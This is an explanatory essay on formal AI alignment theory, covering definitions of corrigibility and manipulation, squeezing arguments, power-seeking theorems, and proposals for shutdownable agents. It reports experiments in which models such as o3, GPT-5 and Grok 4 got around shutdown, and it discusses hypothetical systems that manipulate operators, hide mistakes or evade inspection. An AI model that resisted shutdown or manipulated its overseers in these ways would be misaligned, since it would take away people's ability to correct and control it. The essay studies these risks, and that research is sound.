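A picture frame made of four bevelled bars, each with four long faces, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so *V* − *E* + *F* = 0.

One response is that a picture frame was never a real polyhedron, because real polyhedra have no holes. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring", and Campbell describes it in *Grappling with Monsters* as the most common defence. It rescues the formula but gives no reason for the new definition except that the old one caused trouble. Another response is to claim the formula only for solids without dents or holes. That claim is true but narrower than necessary, because many dented solids also obey the formula.

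Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails. If you cut one face out of the picture frame, the rest will not stretch flat. The pupils can therefore make this step a condition of the theorem by requiring that the solid stretch flat after losing a face.

A small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face meets this condition, but *V* − *E* + *F* = 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Step 2 fails this time because the exposed part of the larger cube's top is a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that no face has a hole in it. Together, the two conditions describe solids whose surface is like a sphere and whose faces are like discs.

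The pupils could instead have defined "Eulerian" solids as those that obey the formula. *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) observes that this label turned out to mark an important class, the polyhedra whose surface is like a sphere. But the formula is a reliable test for this class only if no face has a hole. A cube with a square tunnel through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces. It satisfies the formula, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but its surface, like the picture frame's, is not like a sphere.

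An AI system could have found all these solids quickly, and Lean could have checked the counting. Someone would still have had to decide whether to change the definition of a polyhedron, restrict the theorem or look for a new concept.

*lakatos as dialectical realist* also objects that Lakatos gives proofs and refutations too much credit for conceptual change. The history in Lakatos's own footnotes supports this objection. Around 1639, René Descartes wrote that the number of angles at the corners of a solid's faces is 2*F* + 2*V* − 4, and also that it is twice the number of edges. Together these give 2*E* = 2*F* + 2*V* − 4, which simplifies to *V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

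Descartes never put the two facts together, because he still thought about solids in terms of their angles and faces. A century later, Leonhard Euler made corners, edges and faces the basic things to count while he was trying to classify polyhedra. A computer could have done the algebra for Descartes instantly, but someone would first have had to see a reason to do it.

### Testing definitions with cheap proofs

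Even so, proofs and refutations are much cheaper than they used to be. A theorist with a new definition of corrigibility could ask AI systems to work overnight on several questions:

- Does the definition have any absurd consequences?
- Does any policy meet it while preventing people from pressing the button?
- Can any useful policy meet it?
- Is it equivalent to a rival definition?

With proof automation, the proposal that nobody should be able to tell whether an AI system has acted would fail within minutes. A theorist could discard dozens of such definitions in the time it now takes to write a paper about one, and would often learn why they failed. This would greatly help a small field, and is a good reason to think that automating proofs will also speed up the search for definitions.

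In these tests, an AI system can prove that a policy meets a definition, but a person still has to notice that the policy is dangerous. The danger is easy to notice when the policy hides a button in a toy model, but harder when the policy slowly persuades its operators that they will never need the button.

The tests can also miss whatever the theorist left out of the model. Testing semantic security, even with unlimited computing power, would have taught a theorist a lot about eavesdroppers but nothing about attackers who alter messages, because the model didn't include them.

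### Can AI write definitions itself?

Most research on AI and definitions is about translating existing ones into a formal language. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should translate whole theories, including all their definitions and lemmas, instead of single statements. To state Pythagoras's theorem from scratch, for example, you first need points and lines, then angles and triangles. In April 2026 they reported that the best method translated 71% of a set of geometry theorems after people had formalized everything the theorems depended on. No method tried to formalize those foundations.

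*FormaTheoria* (August 2026) presents an AI workflow that determines which definitions a theorem needs, finds them in the literature and makes them work together in Lean. Its long-term target is the classification of finite simple groups.

*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-written definitions can support later work. Five models formalized textbook definitions from eight subjects, such as error-correcting codes and a branch of game theory. Another AI agent then used each set to state increasingly advanced results, up to research level. Only 40% of the sets supported every later statement without revisions or workarounds, and the best models reached 50%. When the models received clearer versions of the textbook definitions, the average rose to 77.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 100%.

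Some of this improvement came from hindsight, since Pan and colleagues used the later results to find edge cases that the textbooks left out. Alignment theorists can't do this yet, because nobody has proved the later results of their field.

The study does support the idea of testing definitions cheaply. An AI judge that saw only the definitions was right 65% of the time about whether they would work, barely better than the 62.5% it would have got by approving everything. Its accuracy rose to 85% when it also saw formal statements of some basic properties, even without proofs. Writing these statements and running the judge cost about 50 cents per set of definitions, or 11% of the cost of writing the definitions. More advanced statements did not improve its accuracy further.

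None of these projects asked AI to invent a definition for a subject that lacked one. Min and colleagues hope this will become possible once a very large library of formal mathematics and science exists, because software could then search it for patterns that recur in different fields and turn them into general concepts. Algebraists did something similar when they noticed that adding whole numbers and combining the symmetries of a square obey the same few rules, and defined a group as anything that obeys them. Alignment theory has only a handful of formal proofs so far, on subjects as different as debates and lotteries, so such a search would have little to work with.

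## How sharp is the line between formal theory and conceptual work?

Suppose an AI system invents a definition of manipulation and proves that a certain policy never manipulates anyone in that sense. Lean can check the proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether the definition covers everything people mean by manipulation, or for whether AI systems are likely to manipulate people.

This suggests a sharp line, and it is why Carlsmith counts choosing a formal definition as conceptual work, even when the definition leads to theorems. The logician Georg Kreisel argued that people can reason rigorously about informal ideas, and he also thought that formal rigour "does not apply to the discovery or choice of formal rules" (quoted in Dean and Kurokawa, *On the methodology of informal rigour*, 2021).

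But philosophers and logicians have sometimes made a vague idea exact so successfully that hardly anyone still argues about it. They relied heavily on proofs to do this, which makes the line between formal theory and conceptual work look less sharp.

### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that a vague concept has no single correct exact version, so people should look for a useful replacement, a process he called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the replacement should be exact, similar to the old concept, fruitful for further theorizing and, other things being equal, simple. It can be less similar if that makes it more fruitful. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because this made for better biology, even though whales fitted the everyday idea of a fish.

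One of Carnap's own examples is confirmation, as in "this experiment confirms our theory". In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that some innocent-sounding rules about confirmation lead to absurdity. Suppose you look out of the window and see rain:

1. What you see confirms that it is raining.
2. Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms a stronger theory that implies the claim. So what you see confirms "it is raining and the Moon is made of cheese".
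3. Evidence that confirms a theory also confirms whatever follows from the theory. So what you see confirms that the Moon is made of cheese.

Carnap argued that "confirm" can mean either raising the probability of a claim or making the claim probable. Seeing rain raises the probability of the combined claim about rain and cheese, because half of it is now known to be true, but the whole claim remains very improbable. Step 3 is safe only for theories that the evidence makes probable.

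Lean could easily check Hempel's derivation, but that would not show which step to reject. Carnap could identify the step by defining both ideas exactly, in terms of probability. Even so, the two are easy to confuse, and Carnap later admitted mixing them up in parts of the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear along with it. This is a good reply for the concept of confirmation, but it is less reassuring in alignment. People want AI systems not to manipulate them, and a theorem about a precise replacement for manipulation protects them only as far as the replacement resembles the real thing. A proof also can't settle which of two replacements is better. On Carnap's view,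 anyone comparing them has to argue in terms that belong to neither.

### Why people believe the Church–Turing thesis

Sometimes everyone replaces an informal idea with the same formal one. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know which functions a person could compute by following fixed rules, one small step at a time, with no limit on time or paper. The Church–Turing thesis is that these are exactly the functions a Turing machine can compute. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives two reasons to believe it, though neither is a proof. Nobody has found a counterexample, and several attractive ways of making the idea precise pick out the same functions.

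Agreement between definitions is also weaker evidence if their authors shared blind spots. Szabo, in *Human and Machine Computation*, writes that people were also persuaded by Turing's approach, which started from a person calculating by rote and asked what that person could take in at each step. In a 1937 review, Church wrote that Turing's definition had an advantage over his own because it made the match with the ordinary idea "evident immediately".

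People can even prove theorems about computability without defining it. Take all the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start. Put the programs in a list, and call the functions they compute *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on. Now define a new function:

*g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1

You can compute *g*(*n*) by finding the *n*th program on the list, running it on *n* and adding one. But *g* is not on the list, because it differs from each *f*ₙ at *n*. So some computable functions need more than loops of fixed length. Smith rightly regards this as an ordinary mathematical proof, although it relies on an informal idea of what a person can compute. To check it in Lean, somebody would first have to replace that idea with a formal one.

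### The squeezing argument

Kreisel left even less to judgement by placing an informal notion between two exact ones and proving that the exact ones coincide. The best-known example is about valid arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some".

An argument is valid if its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. This argument is invalid: some Greeks are philosophers, some philosophers are rich, so some Greeks are rich. An argument of the same form can have true premises and a false conclusion: some even numbers are prime, some prime numbers are odd, so some even numbers are odd.

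This idea of validity is still vague, because it leaves open what the words may be reinterpreted to mean. Mathematicians talk about some collections of objects that are too large to be sets, for example, and it isn't obvious whether those should count. Smith's version of Kreisel's argument gets around the problem, at least for first-order logic without an equals sign:

1. If the standard rules of proof lead from the premises to the conclusion, the argument is valid. Each rule preserves truth, so a chain of them does too.
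2. If the argument is valid, no reinterpretation about whole numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Any such reinterpretation would be a counterexample, whatever else counts as one.
3. If no reinterpretation about whole numbers does this, the standard rules lead from the premises to the conclusion. This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof of Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem.

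Together these steps lead back to where they started, so the valid arguments are exactly the ones that the rules can prove. The same arguments are valid whether or not the enormous collections count.

Steps 1 and 2 are judgements about an informal idea, so Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, insists that only the part of a squeezing argument about exact concepts is mathematical. That is true, but the judgements have become much easier. People might reasonably have doubted that a short list of rules captures all valid reasoning of this kind, but hardly anyone who accepts classical logic doubts step 1 or step 2.

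Smith warns against expecting too much from the method. Everyday ideas of validity are a jumble. People disagree about whether everything follows from a contradiction, and about whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. They have to take a side on such questions before steps 1 and 2 become obvious. *Squeezing arguments* therefore puts a partly sharpened idea between the jumble and the exact definition. *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure* (De Benedetto, 2021) also posits an intermediate stage in the history of computability. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* goes further and argues that squeezing fails to single out one informal notion of validity.

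### Can anyone squeeze manipulation?

A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, and it doesn't manipulate them into leaving it on. Switching it off is fairly easy to define in a small model, but manipulation is much harder to define.

Suppose a theorist measures manipulation by how far a system moves people's values from where they would have been if it had done nothing. This definition could be exact and fairly simple, but it would misclassify some helpful behavior. A system that teaches someone philosophy at their request may change their values a good deal, and would then count as manipulative. A system that blocks propaganda at a user's request would also count as manipulative, because the propaganda would otherwise have changed the user's values. Carnap allowed an exact concept to depart from the vague concept it replaced when this made it more useful, but here the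 departures would rule out things that people want a corrigible system to do.

A squeezing argument needs one condition that is clearly sufficient for manipulation and one that is clearly necessary. Lying to operators to stop them pressing a shutdown button is clearly sufficient. Changing how likely they are to press it is clearly necessary for manipulating them about the button. Completing the argument would require a proof that every system that changes this probability is lying. But this is false, because a system that honestly reports its faults also changes how likely people are to switch it off.

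The disputed cases lie between those two conditions. For example, a system might say only true things but select the ones that make switching it off look like a bad idea. Theorists could look for conditions that are closer together, and AI could quickly search for systems that meet one condition but not the other. But there may not be a single idea of manipulation between the conditions.

Corrigibility also lacks the kind of agreement that supports the Church–Turing thesis. Suppose a smoker would like to stop craving cigarettes but hasn't asked for help. A system designed to do whatever its user wants might steer the smoker away from cigarettes, while one designed to leave its user's values alone would not. Both designs are natural ways to make corrigibility precise.

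An argument that some AI system won't manipulate people about its off switch would need claims of several kinds:

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| In the model, the chosen policy never manipulates anyone, as defined | Kernel |
| The definition counts hiding the button as manipulation | Kernel |
| Two rival definitions agree about every policy in the model | Kernel |
| Teaching philosophy on request is not manipulation | Judgement |
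| The definition covers everything that people mean by manipulation | Judgement, with the help of examples |
| The model includes every way the system could influence people | Judgement and observation |
| The trained system behaves like the policy in the model | Experiment |
| Manipulation is a realistic threat | Judgement and experiment |

### Carlsmith on judging conceptual work

Carlsmith worries most about claims that rest on judgement. The easiest research to evaluate is what Carlsmith calls "number go up", where a single score measures success, such as how well a language model predicts text. Normal science is fuzzier but still has experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, people think and argue until they reach a view, and they don't get to see the answer afterwards. Philosophers and political thinkers have long disagreed about the same questions.

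Alignment researchers have similar trouble. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that the effective altruism movement spent ten years arguing over whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky considers both of them honest, and expects people to find it even harder to judge advice from AI systems that may be lying. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "fuzzy" when they lack clear criteria and human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

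Not every conceptual advance counts as conceptual research in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that physicists could test. Work can also become easier to check over time. Some ideas about deceptive AI were purely theoretical when first proposed, but researchers can now test them on real models.

If people can't evaluate a kind of research well, they will struggle to get good research of that kind from AI. They may reward a system for flattering their biases, or have no idea what to think of its work. Carlsmith suggests two main remedies.

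- **Use AI to help people judge the work.** Two AI systems could debate its merits, for example, or people could split the evaluation into small pieces. Carlsmith is unsure how far this can go, and doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however someone divided it up.
- **Study the system that produced the work.** Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI system on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, as a clue to how far to trust it on level 3. This fails if the system deliberately misleads them, so they would also need tests for deception and tools for examining its internal reasoning.

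Researchers can test these remedies with experiments where they know the answer but the people using the AI system do not. They could keep recent string theory results out of the training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the system's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or train a system on data from before a certain date and have it forecast what happened next. AI systems could design and run a huge number of these tests, which is one reason Carlsmith wants to automate experimental work early.

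These are good experiments, but most measure whether people can find something the experimenter already knows. An experimenter can plant a mistake in an argument about manipulation, but not a concept that no one in the field has thought of. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a later essay by Carlsmith, adds that ethics may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual work, and may depend on specifically human attitudes. Manipulation is partly an ethical idea, so it may have both problems.

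### Replies to Carlsmith

In the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter describes looking up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Some sources implied about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers. The commenter thinks one figure rested on a hidden assumption, apparently that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between two cells. Spotting that assumption takes conceptual work, even in ordinary biology.

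Carlsmith agreed, but pointed out that experiments could probably test the explanation once somebody had suggested it. The commenter then raised a harder problem, which is that people can usually check an important idea that an AI system says is missing from a paper, but can't check its report that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith compared this to asking AI for a better neural network design. People can test the design the AI suggests without knowing which ideas it missed. The comparison works when missing an idea only makes the result somewhat less efficient. It works less well for a definition of manipulation, where the missed case may be the one a dangerous system exploits. Carlsmith himself pointed out that people can rerun a failed training run but may get no second chance after relying on a flawed safety argument.

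Another commenter would replace the three categories with a single scale from easy to hard to verify. The commenter argued that scientists with good judgement can often tell that a theory is right from early, indirect evidence, and then collect more until everyone else accepts the theory, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers, on this account, have no such way to settle an argument, so bad ideas survive. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification ultimately matters most, but thought it important to explain what makes verification easy, and named experiments and formal methods as two of the main sources.

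### A line between steps

The scale suits individual steps better than whole projects. Kreisel's argument about validity is a few lines long, yet it contains two judgements and a theorem. Goldwasser and Micali's work on encryption contains long proofs and the claim that their guessing games capture what people mean by secrecy. Hubinger and colleagues' paper on networks that pursue their own goals is mostly judgements, but somebody could formalize parts of its reasoning. Formal alignment theory and pre-formal conceptual work therefore differ in their mix of steps. The line is sharp only for individual steps, which a kernel either can or can't check.

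Judgements also vary in difficulty. It is much easier to see that a rule of logic preserves truth than to see that a definition covers every form of manipulation. Kreisel used a theorem to replace a hard judgement with two easy ones. If automated provers made proofs easy to obtain, alignment theorists could attempt this for many more concepts than they could by hand. This is probably the most that automated proof can do for the conceptual side of their work.

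Whether attempts to formalize concepts succeed depends on the concepts. Kreisel observed that traditional ideas often look hopelessly ambiguous at first but then turn out to need only a few distinctions. But his main successes came from logic and mathematics, where people already agreed about most of the examples.

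## What do theorems about ideal agents say about trained neural networks?

A proof that a policy never manipulates anyone applies to a trained network only if the network behaves like that policy. Most theorems in formal alignment theory are about idealized agents, such as one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Training doesn't produce agents like that. It adjusts billions of numbers until a network does well on a large set of examples, and nobody can identify a utility function in the trained network or be sure that it has one.

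A theorem can still be useful when its assumptions are only nearly true. Pythagoras's theorem assumes a flat surface, yet builders use it safely on the round Earth. It fails for very large triangles. For example, a triangle between the North Pole and two points on the equator a quarter of the way around the world from each other has three right angles and three sides of about 10,000 kilometers, but Pythagoras's theorem would make one of those sides about 14,100 kilometers. Anyone who applies a theorem about ideal agents to a network needs to know how far the network is from the ideal and how quickly the conclusion fails as that distance grows.

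### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

AI safety researchers have long argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is shut down. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned a version of this argument into theorems. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Later rewards count for less, and the agent always follows the best possible plan.

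For example, suppose the agent can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, and it stays forever wherever it ends up. A patient agent cares almost entirely about the reward in that final place, so it shuts down only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four places. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and the agent enters the hallway in the other 18.

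The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that, after some relabeling of states, everything the agent could do after the second action is also possible after the first. Now take any probabilities over reward functions, and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many shuffles make the first action likelier to be the best choice as make the second likelier. Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s* as

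Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on, including *R*(*s*). The discount rate *γ* is the value of a reward one step away as a fraction of the same reward now. E is the average over possible reward functions, so a powerful state is useful for many different goals. States with more options have more power, again in at least half of the shuffles that make a difference.

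The philosopher David Thorstad objects to what people infer from these results. He argues that an agent maximizes the rewards it actually has, so if they favor shutdown, it will shut down, no matter how many ways of shuffling them would favor something else. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most shuffles of the true moral values of these actions would favor something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to mug, insult or murder her.

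One reply is that slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of the shuffled reward functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers this the most natural reading of the theorem but finds the claim hard to assess. The theorem does not describe training.

Thorstad also proposes an environment in which the single shutdown state becomes "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Designers could then make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is absurd. A sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. This objection is serious because the person who writes the model decides whether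 shutdown counts as one state or a thousand.

Even an agent that avoids shutdown might not try to take control of anything else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that ideal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. Thorstad points out that money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

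*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. It drops the assumption that each state has a reward and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. Under several definitions of power, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to take the option that gives it more power as the one that gives it less.

But no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that finds nine outcomes fine and one terrible will prefer the first option. An agent that wants only one of the ten will prefer the second, since the first gives that outcome just an 11% chance. Whether more agents prefer the first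 or the second option depends on which kind is more common.

Tarsney's result is more worrying for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected-utility maximizer would want that power, unless getting it required large sacrifices or the agent's prospects were already excellent. But Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so the reply doesn't answer Thorstad's main objection.

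### From ideal agents to trained ones

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorem. During training, an agent receives rewards in some states and never encounters others. Suppose that in a new situation it can either shut down or go to a state it can keep returning to, and that neither state appeared in training. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of those two states gives another function that fits the training data equally well. A sufficiently patient agent with this second function won't shut down. If training is equally likely to produce either function, shutdown is the best choice at most half the time. This proportion falls towards zero as more states to return to are added.

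The weak point is the assumption that training is equally likely to produce every reward function that fits. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of an unattended albino snake. A person who has learned not to steal will leave it alone, even if they have never encountered an albino snake before. Trained networks also generalize to new cases, though imperfectly, whereas in this model training has no influence on unfamiliar states.

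People can also test whether networks avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied once the instructions also explained how to comply.

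Newer models have since surpassed these, and the stakes of the tests were low. But the tests showed that much of the resistance to shutdown came from unclear instructions, which researchers could not have learned by counting reward functions. The theory was useful because it gave them a reason to test shutdown.

### Putting safety first

Other theorems describe designs that would be safe. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate utility terms, in order of priority:

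1. **Deference:** wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. **Switch access:** don't change the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** say only true things.
4. **Caution:** leave other goals about as achievable as they were before.
5. **Task:** do the job well.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five terms, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation. Suppose the weights are 12, 8, 6, 5 and 1, with deference weighted 12 and the task weighted 1, and the task term runs from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the deference term from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 24 points. The agent could gain at most 2 points on the task, so it waits for approval.

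Nayebi proves that an agent that maximizes this sum exactly, in a single round with a person who can switch it off, always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The agent may still do harm, because the person might approve something harmful. A further result guarantees that the agent does no harm on average if the person always switches it off when the evidence suggests this would be better.

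The truthfulness term in Nayebi's model measures only whether the agent's statements are true, in a small formal language where every sentence is either true or false. A system that misleads people with carefully selected facts would receive the maximum score for truthfulness.

Nayebi also proves a theorem for agents that learn the five terms from data and maximize them imperfectly, as a real agent would. Let *ε* be the shortfall in the agent's planning plus four times the error in what it has learned. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most *Cε*, where *C* depends on the weights. With the weights above, *C* is 2.4 if an irreversible act lowers the caution term by at least half a point before weighting. An *ε* of 0.01 would then keep the probability of failure to at most 2.4% per decision. Guaranteeing a probability below 1 in 1,000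 would require an *ε* of about 0.0004.

Here the "error in what it has learned" is the largest error in any possible situation. Tests measure errors only in the situations people think to test. If the network is badly wrong about whether the off switch works in one strange case, the theorem may guarantee nothing, no matter how good the network's average score is.

Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the standard machine-learning challenge of covering enough cases and generalizing well. That is fair, but learning what counts as truthful or irreversible is a large part of the alignment problem. Nayebi reduces what a network must learn for safety from everything that people value to four things.

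### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a policy violates some guarantee with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of what happened before. The probability that it gets through 1,000 steps without a violation is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A policy with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step fails at least once in about 63% of 1,000-step runs. To get through 1,000 steps safely 99% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data, because 1,000 independent test steps without a failure establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

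Real violations may not be independent. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, the average failure rate per step is still 0.001, but 99.9% of runs have no violations. A network that has misunderstood something might well fail in clusters like this, whenever the same situation comes up. But a guarantee that doesn't rely on independence has to allow for the worst pattern, in which no run has more than one violation. The best general upper limit on the chance of failure is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is uninformative.

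Nayebi's theorem for tasks with many steps has a worse problem, because it covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem assumes that three safety margins, which depend on the weights, are all larger than 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the combined weight of the five terms, where *γ* is the discount factor. One margin is always smaller than the weight on caution, and the combined weight is more than four times the weight on caution because three of the other terms have larger weights. So 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be less than 1/4, which makes *γ* less than 1/9. Researchers who train agents for long tasks typically choose a *γ* of about 0.99.

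The limit on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra step. For a ten-step task it is over 400 million times as large as for a single step, so the errors would have to be extremely small. The proof that the assumptions imply *γ* < 1/9 is short, and an AI system asked to look for such consequences could find it quickly.

### Checking an agent that someone has hacked

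An attacker might replace a carefully designed agent with something else, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that does nothing while *P* runs, then does something catastrophic if *P* stops. A program that could always tell whether such agents are safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

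This result rules out only a single test that works for all agents, including agents built to defeat it. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Similarly, people often write programs that they can prove will stop.

Nayebi also argues that if the inspector looks only at a limited number of steps, a randomized test could run in a reasonable time and keep the network's weights and its users' data private. Nayebi states this result for agents whose probability of misbehaving within those steps is exactly zero. That is too strong, because an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of misbehaving per run would pass a million random runs 99.9% of the time.

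A cleverer method won't help in general. An agent could guess a random solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. To confirm that its chance of misbehaving is zero, the inspector would have to show that the puzzle has no solution, and computer scientists doubt that anyone can do this efficiently for all such puzzles. Short checks can show that failures are uncommon, which is useful but weaker than showing that they never happen.

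### Choosing which assumption to break

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses theorems about ideal agents in a way that depends less on networks being ideal. In Thornley's setup, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Thornley lists six conditions on the agent, including that its preferences contain no cycles, that it thinks at least one step ahead, and that it doesn't mind interfering with the button in itself. An agent that meets all six will try to stop people pressing the button if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will try to get someone to press it if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed.

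An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but a second theorem shows that this is hard to arrange. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its run may be short or long, and it may discover between zero and five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. It also has "complete" preferences, meaning that whenever it doesn't prefer one of two options, it values them exactly equally. If it values a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts equally, it must prefer a long run with four facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore be equal in value to at most one long run, so the agent lacks a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

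An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley goes through them looking for one that designers could do without. An agent that can't think one step ahead would be useless, but completeness looks like a more promising condition to drop. People break it too. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn if one of them paid an extra $500 a year, which couldn't happen if they had valued the two exactly equally. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length.

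*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tests a way to do this. Its reward function penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the best strategy is to choose a length at random and do as well as possible within it. The researchers trained language models this way and tested them in unfamiliar situations, where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. An online summary with the same title reports that the average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1% afterwards.

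This is progress, but a probability of 0.23 is far from a guarantee. Thorstad also objects to how much reward the agents give up. In one small game, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects everything. An agent trained in the new way chooses between the short and long games at random, even if the long game offers a million more coins. Cullen and colleagues report that some of their game-playing agents were 11% to 18% more useful than ordinary ones. But their measure of usefulness compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length, so it doesn't count the coins lost by choosing the shorter game.

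Thorstad would rather have agents that care about what people want. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to keep running but treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley replies that nobody knows how to confirm that training has produced a general enough aversion to interfering with the shutdown button. A system trained not to block the button might still hide its mistakes, make threats or build a decoy button.

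Whoever is right, the theorems were useful because they turned a vague worry into a list of conditions that suggested an experiment. This didn't require the network to be an ideal agent, since the experiment tested its behavior directly.

### A theory of what training finds

Krakovna and Kramar had to guess how likely training was to produce each reward function. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, replaces such guesses with a calculation. The theory concerns the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and doesn't assume that the network has goals.

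The theory starts from Bayesian learning. Imagine every possible setting of the weights, each with some initial probability. After *n* training examples, a setting with average loss *L* keeps a share of its probability proportional to *e*^(−*nL*), where the loss measures how badly it predicts an example. Now take a whole region of similar settings around one good solution. Up to smaller terms, the negative logarithm of the region's total share is its free energy,

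*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*.

Here *L* is the lowest loss in the region and log is the natural logarithm. Bayesian learning favors regions with low free energy. The term *nL* penalizes inaccurate solutions, and *λ* log *n* penalizes solutions that work only when the weights are set very precisely.

The learning coefficient *λ* describes how much the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss much. As *δ* shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *δ* of the best shrinks roughly like *δ*^*λ*. If a network has one weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the settings with loss below *δ* form an interval of length 2*δ*^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2*δ*^(1/4) and *λ* is 1/4. The second solution is flatter, so it has a smaller *λ* and a wider interval. When *δ* = 0.0001, its interval is 0.2 wide, compared with 0.02 for the first.

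In simple statistical models, *λ* is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is usually much smaller, because many changes to the weights leave the output the same. For example, if a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and *a* is zero, the output is zero whatever *b* is. Mathematicians call such models singular, and the standard formulas of statistics fail for them.

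Suppose two solutions have the same loss after *n* = 1,000,000 examples, but one has *λ* = 10 and the other *λ* = 50. Their free energies differ by

(50 − 10) × log 1,000,000 ≈ 40 × 13.8 ≈ 553.

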